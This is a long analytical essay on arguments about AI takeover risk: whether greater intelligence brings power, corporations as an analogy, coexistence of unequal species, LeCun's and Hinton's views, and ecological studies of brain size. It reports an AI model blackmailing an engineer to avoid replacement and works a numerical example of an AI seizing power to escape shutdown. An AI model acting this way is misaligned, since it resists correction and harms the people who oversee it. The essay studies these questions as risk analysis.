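Grace points out that people who expect intelligence to win in the long run may be relying on either of two claims, which she illustrates with two parties, Charlotte and David. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, her share will tend to grow. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent than David, her share will grow even if he has more control. Grace knows of no theoretical reason to expect intelligence to win out in this way.

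The first claim and the second are easy to confuse because both say that an advantage grows, but they have opposite effects when the smarter party starts out behind. Suppose David has $100 million and Charlotte has $1 million. His money grows by 5 percent a year, and hers grows by 10 percent because she is smarter. She catches up after about 99 years. But if the first claim is also true, and David's larger fortune gets him better deals so that his money grows by 10 percent too, she never catches up. People often cite the tendency of power to attract more power as a reason to fear AI, but it protects humans for as long as they have most of the power.

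Charlotte would still overtake David if her intelligence raised her growth rate enough. The second claim therefore needs evidence about the size of the effect, which examples of smart parties that were already ahead can't provide. Researchers would have to follow smarter parties that started out poorer or weaker for long enough to see how many caught up. The income studies come closest, but they compare men's test scores with their later pay without separating those who started out rich from those who didn't. Keuschnigg and colleagues suspect that family resources or luck explain extreme success better than ability does, which favours the first claim.

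### The comparison with corporations

Grace's broadest objection is that the usual argument for AI risk would also prove that corporations are about to destroy the world. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and a firm that cares only about revenue may harm society to get it. Large firms can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. Yet most people regard them as a serious problem that governments can manage, not as a threat to human survival. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes the broader claim in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years.

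A corporation, unlike an AI, consists of people, so it can't do anything without them. Its employees need clean air and safe streets like everyone else, and some of them will tell a reporter if it plans to do serious harm. Because they only partly share its goals, it coordinates badly, and hiring more people makes that worse. A corporation therefore has no clear way of becoming more capable than the rest of humanity. An AI that needs people to run its power stations would face some of these restraints, but it would face none of them if it had robots that could do the work.

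Grace anticipates this reply. She says that if corporations are safe because they depend on people, then anyone arguing for AI risk has to mention that dependence. She is right, and the short version of the second species argument leaves it out. The comparison with corporations shows that great ability and bad goals aren't enough for a takeover, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that can do without human staff. Even corporations have sometimes taken control when they had the means. The East India Company, for example, had its own army and ruled much of India.

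### How large the gap is

A common objection to the evidence about incomes is that people are all nearly equal in intelligence. Bostrom's scale puts the "village idiot" almost next to Ed Witten, so comparing their salaries would reveal little about a machine far above both. Grace answers that the human range is wide, at least in chess. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much. She puts the best players about 2,000 points above the worst, and an amateur perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the world champion's level until 1997.

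But chess skill depends heavily on practice, so it is a poor guide to how much people differ in intelligence generally. A trait can also matter little within a narrow range and a great deal outside it. Among professional basketball players, height only weakly predicts who scores most, but a team of six-year-olds would lose every game to them. The studies of income neither support nor rule out something similar for intelligence, because they include no one whose intelligence is outside the human range, as the machine's would be.

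Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that many of Grace's objections no longer apply if the argument for AI risk takes a slightly different form. In their version, it matters little whether an AI slightly smarter than a person could overpower humanity. People want things that are very hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease, and will keep building more capable systems to get them until one is capable enough to overpower humanity. This is a serious reply to Grace's point about the Manhattan Project, but it assumes that human defences won't keep pace with AI. A modern soldier could defeat a crowd of ancient ones, but no single soldier today can seize even a small city, because everyone else's weapons have improved too.

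### What AI can take from the shared stock

Grace herself raises the strongest objection to her position. If human power comes from a shared stock of knowledge, an AI can read most of it, whereas Alice was born before it had accumulated. Some of it is hard to learn by reading, because people also learn by copying habits, and a factory contains its designers' work in a form that even its owner may be unable to explain. But Grace's best guess is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at drawing on the stock and at coordinating with one another. AI would then be better placed to compete with humans than we would expect from its individual intelligence alone.

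Copying weakens the argument from the Manhattan Project too. Grace says we shouldn't expect a single system to achieve what a whole society does "unless it is a society-scale entity". Another of Patel's readers observed that an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. A hundred thousand copies could match the project's headcount, though they would depend on other people for chips to run on and, to build a bomb, for uranium. Grace accepts that numbers matter. She thinks all AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if their combined capability were slightly above von Neumann's, but probably could if it matched that of a million human civilizations.

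After these concessions, Grace's argument about knowledge gives little protection against AI, but her arguments about ownership and permission still hold. An AI can read every book on banking and still have no bank account, and if a million copies of it work for their owners, the owners get the wealth. These restraints last only as long as people maintain them. Grace expects AIs without rights, money or trust to gain power slowly, but she allows that they might eventually take it anyway.

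## The case that unequal parties usually coexist

Someone can believe that AI will be far more powerful than people and still expect people to be fine. People who hold this view can accept that greater cognition brings greater power, but they reject link 2, from greater power to the elimination or subjection of the weaker party. Their usual evidence is that powerful species seldom bother with weak ones.

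Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes this case at length in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page lists the essay under another title, with the date December 10, 2022. The essay responds to a six-premise argument in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith thinks that if agents much more intelligent than people had problematic objectives, they would plausibly have reasons to seek power over people. Brennan-Marquez supposes that such an agent already exists and asks what it would do with its power.

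### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

He thinks that parties with different goals mostly settle into one of three relations. In mutualism, both gain. Bees sting, and people could probably eradicate them, but bees also pollinate crops, so people have a reason to protect them. In avoidance, each side does better by keeping away than by fighting, as when a diver swims away from a jellyfish. The third, which he considers by far the most common, is indifference. People don't think about plankton, so they neither help nor avoid them.

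He imagines a "Bee Intelligentsia" in 10,000 BC, writing papers to warn that humans may one day pursue goals that are catastrophic for bees. He says the bees would be right that there was a risk but would overestimate it, because they had overlooked how useful their pollination is to humans. The parable depends on the choice of bees, though. A dodo intelligentsia could have written the same paper in 1500 without overestimating the risk, since humans later drove dodos to extinction.

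One version of the essay attaches probabilities, which Brennan-Marquez calls "intelligent guesswork".

| AI's goals compared with human goals | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| In direct conflict | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Unrelated | 70% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.35% |

He gives the total as about 9 percent. (His printed sum uses 50 percent instead of 25 percent for the chance of catastrophe in a direct conflict, which would make the total almost 15 percent.) He then lowers his estimate to 1 to 3 percent to allow for the chance that no such AI ever appears.

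Even 9 percent isn't very reassuring if it applies to each powerful misaligned AI separately. With ten such AIs and independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 61 percent. The more serious problem is that the estimate depends mostly on how often goals conflict, because three quarters of the total comes from the row for direct conflict.

### Which species to count

Brennan-Marquez says his figures approximate what happens when a much more capable species begins to interact with a less capable one. But his main evidence for indifference is the huge number of species in the deep ocean and in extreme climates, with which people hardly interact. We can learn very little from these cases about what happens when two parties want the same resources.

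An AI would start out competing with people for resources, because it would need chips, buildings and electricity that people also want for other things. The essay also grants that the AI seeks power, and humans currently hold most of the power it could seek, whereas people don't seek power over plankton.

An AI's goal can conflict with people's goals even if it has nothing to do with people, as the math problem in Bostrom's example does. Brennan-Marquez's example of a harmless goal is to "exhaustively master the game of Go". But Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an AI that took "exhaustively" literally could use every computer on the planet and still need more.

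If the probability of direct conflict is 80 percent instead of 25, unrelated goals get 15 percent, and his other figures stand, the total more than doubles, from 9 percent to about 20. That is still far from certain disaster, because he expects most conflicts to end without a catastrophe. He could be right. Rats and crows compete with people for food and do very well. But a count of the species that now live alongside humans leaves out the ones that humans have already wiped out. The useful figure would be how often the weaker party survives when both need the same things, which is close to what ecologists study in coexistence theory.

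A stronger party's indifference is poor protection for a weaker one. Brennan-Marquez admits that people have been indifferent to many rainforest plants and animals, which are "considerably worse off for it". He replies that such harm is rare among all the species that people ignore. But how rare it is depends on how much the stronger party does. A few million people with stone tools could ignore plankton without affecting them. People still ignore plankton just as completely, but there are now eight billion people with power stations, and they are making the oceans warmer and more acidic.

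*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay for the same contest, applies this to humans and argues that they would be in danger if a superintelligent AI functioned best without clean air, clean water or a stable climate.

### The cost of leaving someone alone

Brennan-Marquez's central argument is that a more capable party can eliminate a threat more easily, but can also avoid it or cooperate with it more easily. We therefore can't predict which it will choose from its capability alone; we also have to compare the effort each option takes. He imagines that people suddenly acquire a technology that can kill whole schools of jellyfish. If the same technology let each diver kill only the jellyfish she met, people would probably prefer that to eradicating all of them.

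Capability alone doesn't determine whether a stronger party avoids a weaker one, but it could influence the choice if it reduces some disadvantages faster than others. Avoidance takes effort, and it means giving up whatever the stronger party could gain by not keeping away. Greater skill reduces the effort, but if both parties need the same land, it doesn't make that land less valuable.

Suppose eliminating a neighbour takes 100 units of effort, while avoiding it takes 10 units and means giving up land worth 5. As the stronger party becomes more capable, both options take proportionately less effort.

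| Capability | Cost of elimination | Cost of avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 |

At the first two levels, the stronger party leaves its neighbour alone. At the third, eliminating the neighbour takes less effort than coexisting with it, even though the stronger party's goals haven't changed and its need for the land hasn't grown.

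Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI that needed energy might invent a better way of collecting it instead of seizing the power grid, or might share the grid to keep the peace. The invention would help avoid conflict if the AI's needs were limited, but an AI that could always use more energy would have a reason to use the invention and seize the grid as well.

Sharing to keep the peace makes sense as long as the weaker party can do serious damage in a war. Brennan-Marquez points out that small groups have often done this to much stronger ones, and that destroying an opponent tends to get harder as the opponent adapts. This is a good reason to expect restraint between parties that aren't too unequal. But when the gap is very wide, he relies on the comparison with plankton, which people ignore because they are harmless, while the earlier argument requires the weaker party to be dangerous. Humans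 facing a powerful AI could fit neither argument, because they could be strong enough to get in its way but too weak to deter it.

The most obvious way for people to obstruct an AI is to switch it off. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models a self-interested AI that makes a series of choices and faces possible shutdown, and asks when it would do better to seize power than to keep cooperating.

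Whether an AI cooperates or seizes power can depend on its circumstances, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a cooperative AI gains one unit of whatever it values each year, and there is a 10 percent chance each year that people shut it down. It can expect 10 units in total. If it seized power, the yearly risk would fall to 1 percent and it could expect 100 units. But an attempt succeeds only 3 times in 10, and failure means immediate shutdown. The attempt is therefore worth 30 units on average, more than the 10 from cooperating, so the AI makes it. It would keep cooperating if better security cut its chance of success below 1 in 10, or if the yearly risk of shutdown were only 2 percent, which would make cooperation worth 50 units. Neither change requires a less intelligent AI, which supports Brennan-Marquez's claim that capability doesn't decide the matter. The example doesn't support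 his optimism, though, because the AI attacks people who have done nothing except keep an off switch.

### How long usefulness lasts

Mutualism would be the best of the three outcomes for humans, but it depends on their having something to offer. Brennan-Marquez argues that bees are safe partly because pollination is "not trivial to replace". Horses and mules, however, lost most of their work to tractors and trucks, and their number in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People bred fewer horses rather than exterminating them, and some still keep them for pleasure.

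Brennan-Marquez replies that an AI might keep people around because they could be useful one day. He compares this to wolves in Ethiopia that walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. An AI might well want to keep its options open, but it wouldn't need eight billion people for that, just as plant breeders preserve old varieties of wheat by keeping some seeds in a freezer.

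He also accepts that an AI might in some sense "farm" humans. He argues that this needn't be a catastrophe, since domesticated Bengal cats don't have to find their own food. Chickens are a less comforting example, because although they are the most numerous birds on Earth, most of those that farmers raise for meat die within a couple of months. Domesticated species coexist with humans, but humans dominate them about as completely as one species has ever dominated another.

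### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

An AI might also leave people alone because it has no desire for power. Yann LeCun argues in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he said that the desire to dominate "is not correlated with intelligence at all". He said that many of the smartest people don't want to be anyone's boss, and that orangutans have no drive to dominate because they aren't social animals and it would be useless to them.

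The interviewer objected that the people who do want to dominate are the ones who end up in power. This is a good objection, because if one AI system in a hundred wanted power, it wouldn't help much that the other 99 didn't, unless they stopped it. LeCun expects "smarter, good AIs" to take down the bad ones, as police do with criminals. But if the wish to dominate really is unrelated to intelligence, there is no reason to expect the good AIs to be smarter. They would have to rely on numbers, or on people giving them more computing power.

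Orangutans are also an awkward example for LeCun. Companies clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land for palm oil, not because they have an urge to dominate orangutans.

LeCun also argues that AI will be subservient because "we set their goals". Everitt and colleagues' point about intermediate goals applies here, since an AI can seek control as a means to a goal that people gave it. Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* mentions an AI model that tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced, which is some evidence of behaviour that nobody asked for. One incident doesn't establish a general drive to survive. The model may have picked up the idea from human writing, but it would still have acquired it without any engineer deciding to build it in.

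In practice, LeCun also relies on engineers to make AI submissive, rather than on the absence of bad drives. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes LeCun's plan to hard-wire guardrails into AI systems, including subservience to humans, empathy and simple rules such as not running people over. He compares these to the instincts evolution gave animals.

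### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton doubts that AI would stay submissive, because a system much smarter than people would find ways around attempts to control it. He would rather build AI that cares about people. His model, given in Rogelberg's report, is a mother whose baby controls her.

A baby can control its mother, even though she is smarter and stronger, because she can't bear to hear it cry. Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that evolution put a great deal of work into this arrangement. Hormones reward a mother for looking after her baby, and she genuinely cares about it. Evolution favoured these drives because mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants. The baby's control depends on the mother having these drives, so its crying wouldn't control an animal that lacked them towards it, such as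 a leopard.

A baby has limited control even over its mother. She decides where the family lives, and she takes the scissors away even when the baby protests. The mother wins any serious conflict, and the baby is safe because she usually wants what is good for it. Hinton accepts this consequence, and told Zhao, "We are the babies." TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

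Egan reports that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li called it the wrong way to frame the problem, because no human should have to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. That might preserve more dignity, but if the AI collaborates only because doing so benefits it, people would be in the same position as the horses.

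Letters to the Guardian also challenged Hinton's claim that this is the only example (Withers and Burt, 2025, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). Rachel Withers pointed to coronaviruses, and George Burt to slavery and political oppression, which succeed whether or not the oppressors are more intelligent than their victims. Burt's examples show that one group can control another without being cleverer or loved, but oppressors and oppressed are all human, so the examples don't show that this would work across a very large gap in intelligence.

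Nobody yet knows how to build a maternal AI, including Hinton, who told the conference that the technical method wasn't clear to him. The philosopher Paul Thagard, cited by TechCentral.ie, objects that maternal instincts are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. An artificial version may still be possible, since aeroplanes fly without feathers, but engineers can't just copy the original. AI also doesn't become caring just by improving. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, September 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that the main concern of AI systems at present "is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them.

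If developers did succeed, Hinton expects the AI to keep caring, even if it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instinct to make life easier, because they know their child would suffer. By the same reasoning, an AI would keep a bad goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does, so developers would need to get the caring right before the AI could resist correction. Hinton accepts that some AI mothers might go rogue, and thinks only other AI mothers could restrain them.

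Directing care at the right target is hard, even for evolution. Reed warblers wear themselves out feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, because their parental drive responds to a gaping mouth and a begging call, even from another species' chick. An AI that learned to respond to signs of human well-being could similarly pursue those signs for their own sake, like the machine in Bostrom's example that uses electrodes to make people smile.

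## Do brainier animal species do better?

The three positions above rely mostly on examples such as gorillas, gnats and bees. But biologists have also compared hundreds of species, and many individuals within a species, to see whether those with larger brains or quicker learning are more successful. Their results bear on link 1 of the second species argument, that greater cognition gives greater power.

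Most of these studies measure whether animals establish a population in a new place, survive a crisis or leave more young. A species can do all of that without dominating any other. But an ability that wins conflicts over food and space should also help animals survive and spread, so an ability that doesn't help with either seems unlikely to bring power.

### Released in a new place

For centuries people have moved animals around the world and released them, on purpose or by accident. Many of these introductions failed. Introductions are a good test of cognition because the animals face food, predators and weather that their ancestors never met, and flexible behaviour ought to help most in those conditions. Biologists use the term *establishment success* for whether the released animals start a self-sustaining population.

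In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Daniel Sol, Richard Duncan and colleagues analysed 645 introductions of 195 bird species, counting repeated releases of one species in one area as a single introduction. They controlled for how closely the species were related, since close relatives share many traits besides brain size and so aren't independent cases. In their final model, the estimates were 0.973 for the number of birds released, 0.625 for habitat generalism (the variety of habitats a species uses) and 0.526 for relative brain size.

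These estimates show that each predictor was associated with success at given levels of the other two, but not which mattered most. Each estimate gives the rise in the odds of success, on a logarithmic scale, when a predictor goes up by one unit, and the predictors are measured in different units. The estimate for brain size is about half the one for numbers, but measuring brain size in units half as big would halve its estimate again, to 0.263. To rank the predictors, analysts would first need to standardise them by dividing each one by its typical spread across species.

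The 2005 study also found evidence that large brains helped because the animals that had them innovated more, for instance by taking up new foods, and not through a side effect unrelated to cognition. This is some of the best evidence for link 1 in this field.

The evidence that the number of founders matters is stronger. *Propagule pressure* is the number of individuals released to found a population, in one release or several. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) pooled 56 studies of animals and plants and found that higher propagule pressure helped in every subset of the data. In 11 experimental studies, each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (95 percent interval, 7 to 18.5). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if ten founders succeed 20 percent of the time,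 a hundred should succeed about 74 percent of the time. The critical range is 10 to 100 individuals. Above it, success is very likely but never certain.

Small groups die out largely through bad luck. A storm can kill every member, and a group with only males left will produce no more young, however intelligent they are.

Some critics suspected that the effect of propagule pressure came mainly from New Zealand, where settlers' societies released many foreign birds and mammals. Cassey and colleagues found the effect just as strong in local experiments as in worldwide surveys. Because experimenters can choose whether to release 10 fish or 100, we also know that releasing more animals makes success more likely. The evidence on brain size in birds is observational, and people chose which species to ship, so relative brain size could partly stand in for some other trait that the models left out.

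Birds may also be a favourable case. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) examined 561 introductions of 72 reptile and amphibian species. After allowing for the number of separate introductions, they found that species with larger relative brain size were more likely to succeed in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions. The evidence was weak in three of those six, and two of those three had only three recorded failures between them, so there was little to compare the successes with.

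In Australasia, by contrast, species with smaller brains did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that resources there are too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy. This is plausible, but they proposed it after their prediction that large brains would help had failed. They also point out that these species, which are reptiles and amphibians, have nothing directly analogous to the forebrain of birds and mammals. A larger brain might therefore help reptiles and amphibians through sharper senses or better control of movement rather than greater intelligence.

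Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014), in *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, tested learning directly instead of comparing brain sizes. They studied two small skinks that live side by side in Sydney's suburbs. The delicate skink has colonised Hawaii, New Zealand and Lord Howe Island. The garden skink hasn't colonised anywhere, although New Zealand's border inspectors have found both species in incoming goods. Sixteen lizards of each species entered a Y-shaped maze once a day for 15 days, with a cricket always in the same arm. The delicate skink took longer to reach the cricket because it spent more of its time motionless. Neither species got better at choosing the correct arm. The maze apparently measured nervousness more than learning, so the result doesn't show that the two species are equally intelligent, but it gives no support to the idea that the invader is more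 intelligent.

Dickinson, Young and colleagues (2023) also found no benefit from larger brains in *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order Psittaciformes) Success*. Birdwatchers have recorded 73 foreign parrot species in the contiguous United States, and about a third of them breed there. Species with relatively large brains were not significantly more likely to breed (p = 0.341; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time). The only significant predictor of breeding was the time since a species first arrived.

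Dickinson and colleagues call their model cursory, and it has no data on how many birds escaped. Time since arrival may partly reflect that number, because species that people have kept for longer have had more chances to escape. All parrots also have large brains for birds, so comparing them with each other can't show whether parrots do better than pigeons.

Intelligence may also have helped parrots spread, but only because it appeals to people. People like clever, colourful birds, and legal traders alone moved more than 16 million parrots between countries from 1975 to 2016, which raised the number of birds that could start new populations. The same appeal has done parrots great harm. African grey parrots can learn more than a hundred words, and Ghana has lost 90 to 99 percent of its grey parrots since 1992, largely because people wanted to own them.

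### Who died out

If cognition helps animals cope with change, brainier species should also survive crises more often. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) tests this for the period from about 115,000 to 500 years ago, when human hunting, climate change or both wiped out many large mammals. Brains don't fossilise, so the researchers compared the volume of the skull cavity in 50 extinct species and 291 living ones. On average, the survivors' brains were 53 percent larger for their body size, after the researchers allowed for differences between orders (broad groups such as carnivores and primates).

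The figure depends heavily on how the model treats kinship between species. The difference was 83 percent when the model ignored kinship and 14 percent when it included the full family tree, which fitted the data best. The figure fell so much because the smallest brains belonged to a few groups of related animals, including giant ground sloths, the armoured glyptodonts and *Diprotodon*, a one-tonne relative of the wombat. These groups lived in South America and Australia, where extinctions were worst and the animals had no experience of human hunters. They may have died out because of their small brains, or just because of where they lived.

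Body mass mattered more than brain size for survival. A model with body mass and kinship explained 81 percent of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised that to 84 percent. The improvement was statistically clear, but a small animal with a modest brain was still more likely to survive than a very large animal with a big one. Among very large animals, brain size may have made the difference, since today's elephants have large brains and the extinct American mastodon had a relatively small one.

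Dembitzer and colleagues also mention a case closer to direct competition. Some researchers think dingoes outcompeted thylacines and Tasmanian devils on the Australian mainland partly because dingoes have larger brains. This is only a hypothesis, but it is what link 1 would predict.

Among living mammals in Nigeria, by contrast, species with larger brains were at higher risk of extinction. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) compared five traits across 314 species, standardising them so that they could be ranked as predictors of risk. Brain mass was the most consistent predictor across separate threats, including hunting, farming, building and climate change. Only a small geographic range predicted overall risk better.

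A weakness of this study, which the fossil one avoids, is that Asanbe used absolute brain mass instead of relative brain size. Heavier animals usually have heavier brains, and the two traits are so closely linked that any model will struggle to separate their effects. The result isn't simply due to larger animals being at higher risk, since greater body mass went with lower overall risk. The studies also measured different outcomes. Asanbe looked at threatened species, which may still recover, while the fossil study looked at species that are already extinct, such as *Diprotodon*.

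Even so, the two findings don't have to conflict, because large brains tend to come with slow reproduction. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) reports this pattern in primates. When relative brain size is one standard deviation larger (a measure of the typical spread between species), females start breeding 0.6 standard deviations later and give birth 0.5 standard deviations less often, while maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer. On those figures alone, larger-brained primates would seem more likely to go extinct.

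Song and van Schaik then found a benefit that offsets some of the loss. Across 18 wild primate species, young females were more likely to survive to breeding age in larger-brained species, and brain size had a stronger effect than body size. This is probably because the parents protect and feed their young for longer, although a slow pace of life alone might produce the same pattern. All the populations lived in largely undisturbed habitats where nobody hunted them.

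A slow-breeding species can absorb almost no extra deaths before its population shrinks. The numbers below are for two invented species, per 100 adults per year.

| | Large brain, slow breeder | Small brain, fast breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Young that survive to breed | 6 | 35 |
| Ordinary deaths | 5 | 25 |
| **Change in a normal year** | **+1** | **+10** |
| Extra deaths from hunting | 2 | 8 |
| **Change with hunting** | **−1** | **+2** |
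| Extra deaths from drought | 0.5 | 15 |
| **Change with drought** | **+0.5** | **−5** |

Hunters kill only a quarter as many of the large-brained species as of the other, yet the large-brained species is the one that declines. In a run of droughts, it survives because it remembers where the water is, while the other species disappears. An ape can learn to avoid hunters, but it can't do much about a bulldozer. Flexible behaviour helps against both hunting and drought, but it is enough only when it prevents nearly all the extra deaths.

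This explanation is plausible but unproven. Dembitzer and colleagues considered whether slow reproduction had cancelled the benefit of large brains during the earlier extinctions, and found no sign that it had. Some of the difference could also arise because those extinctions had already removed many small-brained giants, which would have made today's large-brained mammals look safer by comparison.

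### What a better brain costs

Breeding experiments can test cause and effect more directly than comparisons between species. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes one such experiment, done in Sweden with guppies, a small tropical fish. The researchers started with three populations of 75 pairs. In each population, they bred one line from the parents with the largest brains for their body length and another from those with the smallest. Repeating the selection in three populations guards against a fluke in any one pair of lines.

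After only two generations, guppies in the large-brained lines had brains 9 percent larger than those in the small-brained lines. Their guts were smaller, by 8 percent in females and 20 percent in males, and they didn't make up for this by eating more or digesting better. Large-brained females also grew more slowly as juveniles, which is dangerous because it keeps them small for longer, but by adulthood they were the same size as small-brained females.

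*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that large-brained females were better at learning whether two or four symbols marked the side of the tank with food. Healy and Rowe suggested that fish whose brains need more energy might feed more and so get more practice at the task. The team replied that large-brained females were no keener to feed than small-brained ones. Large-brained fish did, however, have fewer young.

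Having fewer young is a disadvantage only if better survival doesn't make up for it. In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) note that large-brained guppies survived better than small-brained ones when they shared their water with predators. A large brain could therefore be worth the energy it uses in some streams but not in others.

Fruit flies bred to learn better did worse in other ways. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki gave flies a choice of orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then offered both jellies without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the jelly that had never been bitter. Over the generations, this favoured flies that learned which jelly was bitter and remembered it. Flies from the lines bred for learning competed less well as larvae. In a 2008 experiment by Joep Burger and colleagues, their lives were also about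 15 percent shorter. Flies bred for long-term memory coped worse with drying out.

The competition between larvae is about as close as these experiments come to a conflict over resources, and the better learners lost. This is a counterexample to the idea that more cognition always means more power, but a limited one. A larva feeding in a laboratory vial has very little to learn, so the better learners had the disadvantages of their ability with few of its benefits.

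The pheasants mentioned earlier faced more realistic conditions. Madden and colleagues raised the chicks in captivity and taught them that one location or colour meant a mealworm. Then they switched the reward to the other and measured how fast each bird adapted. They released the ten-week-old birds into an open-topped pen on a farm with foxes. About 60 days later, 76 of the 154 birds were still alive. The survivors had been about 30 percent slower to adapt to the switch than the birds that died, and the relation held after the researchers allowed for sex and body mass.

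The researchers didn't breed the pheasants for slowness, so this is only a correlation, and a fragile one. It was about the same size in both years, but when they analysed the years separately, it was significant only in the first. Their most interesting explanation is that inflexibility may have helped because the farm's grain feeders stayed in the same place. Birds that kept returning to them would eat well and meet fewer predators than birds that readily tried other places. Birds that learned the original rule quickly were more likely to survive if they were heavy, but more likely to die if they were light.

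### Clever individuals in the wild

The pheasant research is one of many studies that test individual animals and then track what happens to them. *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) compiles 45 such studies, which covered 26 species and reported 211 relationships between performance on a cognitive test and survival, reproduction or a proxy for either.

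| Result | Relationships |
|---|---|
| Better performers did better | 48 |
| Worse performers did better | 14 |
| No significant relationship | 149 |

This gives link 1 some support, though weak. If cognition made no difference, about 11 of the 211 results would still be significant at the usual threshold, roughly half in each direction. The actual number of positive results is about nine times as high as that. The count also misses real effects in studies too small to detect them.

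Some of the positive results probably come from how studies are conducted and published. Journals have been more likely to publish significant findings, and none of the 45 studies had registered its analysis in advance. Larger studies should be better at finding real effects, but they were less likely to report one. More than two thirds of the significant relationships held only under a restriction, such as only for males or only for heavy animals, and the freedom to choose such restrictions makes it easier for analysts to find some relationship.

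The benefit was easier to find for survival than for reproduction. After adjusting for other differences between studies, the 2025 review estimated the chance of a significant result at 43 percent for survival and 9 percent for reproduction. But most studies of reproduction counted the young from one year at most, and many of the animals breed for several years, so the counts may be a poor guide to how many young an animal has over its lifetime.

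Mountain chickadees provide the most convincing case that natural selection can reward cognition. These small North American birds hide food and depend on finding it again in winter. Those with better spatial memory are more likely to survive until spring, and the ability is strongly heritable. But it is a specialised skill that solves one problem the birds face every year, and it gives them no more power over predators such as hawks.

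Sol and colleagues, in their 2025 review, explain why cases this good are rare. Testing wild animals is slow and expensive, so samples are small, and most studies last two or three years. If a good memory helps mainly in one terrible winter per decade, a study that short can easily miss the benefit. Researchers have rarely shown that the abilities they test are heritable in the wild, and attempts have had mixed results. In social species, comparing individuals can hide the benefit. If one magpie works out where the food is and the rest follow her, they all eat, and the clever bird appears to do no better than her neighbours.

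The review also distinguishes *relative fitness*, which compares an individual with others in its population, from *absolute fitness*, which is the number of offspring it contributes to the next generation. Absolute fitness determines whether the population grows. If the cleverest animals in a forest leave 0.9 offspring each and the rest leave 0.6, the cleverest have much higher relative fitness, but the population is still shrinking. This distinction matters a good deal for link 1 because nearly all the studies of individuals measure relative fitness, while a species gains ground on other species only through absolute fitness.

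More time and funding could fix some of these problems. Sol and colleagues propose a collaboration called "ManyWilds", modelled on existing ones for primates and birds, in which teams would study many wild populations using the same methods. To help answer the question here, the teams would have to follow large numbers of animals over whole lifetimes, find out which abilities are heritable, and record whether the populations grow or shrink.

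The more direct test would be an experiment, and the guppies suit it well. Researchers could stock separate ponds with 5, 20 or 80 fish from a large-brained or a small-brained line, add predators to half of the ponds, and follow them for several generations. This would show how many extra founders would match the advantage of a 9 percent larger brain. They could then put both lines in the same pond, with the large-brained fish outnumbered ten to one. If the large-brained line still regularly took over, that would support link 1 in a way that none of the surveys can. If the more numerous line usually won, whichever brain size it had, intelligence would look like a modest advantage that numbers can easily outweigh, at least in guppies.

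## What decides whether unequal species coexist

The surveys of brain size measured how well a species did, not what happened to the species living next to it. Ecologists have a separate theory about that. Its main result is that the same competitive advantage can wipe out one neighbour and be harmless to another, depending on how much each neighbour needs the same things as the stronger species.

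### Same needs, one survivor

Suppose two species live on a single food in a place that never changes, and one of them can survive on slightly less of it. That species keeps multiplying until the food is too scarce for the other, which dies out. Even a tiny difference is enough, though a smaller one takes longer to have this effect. Ecologists call this *competitive exclusion*. The general principle is that species can coexist by dividing up resources only if there are at least as many resources as species.

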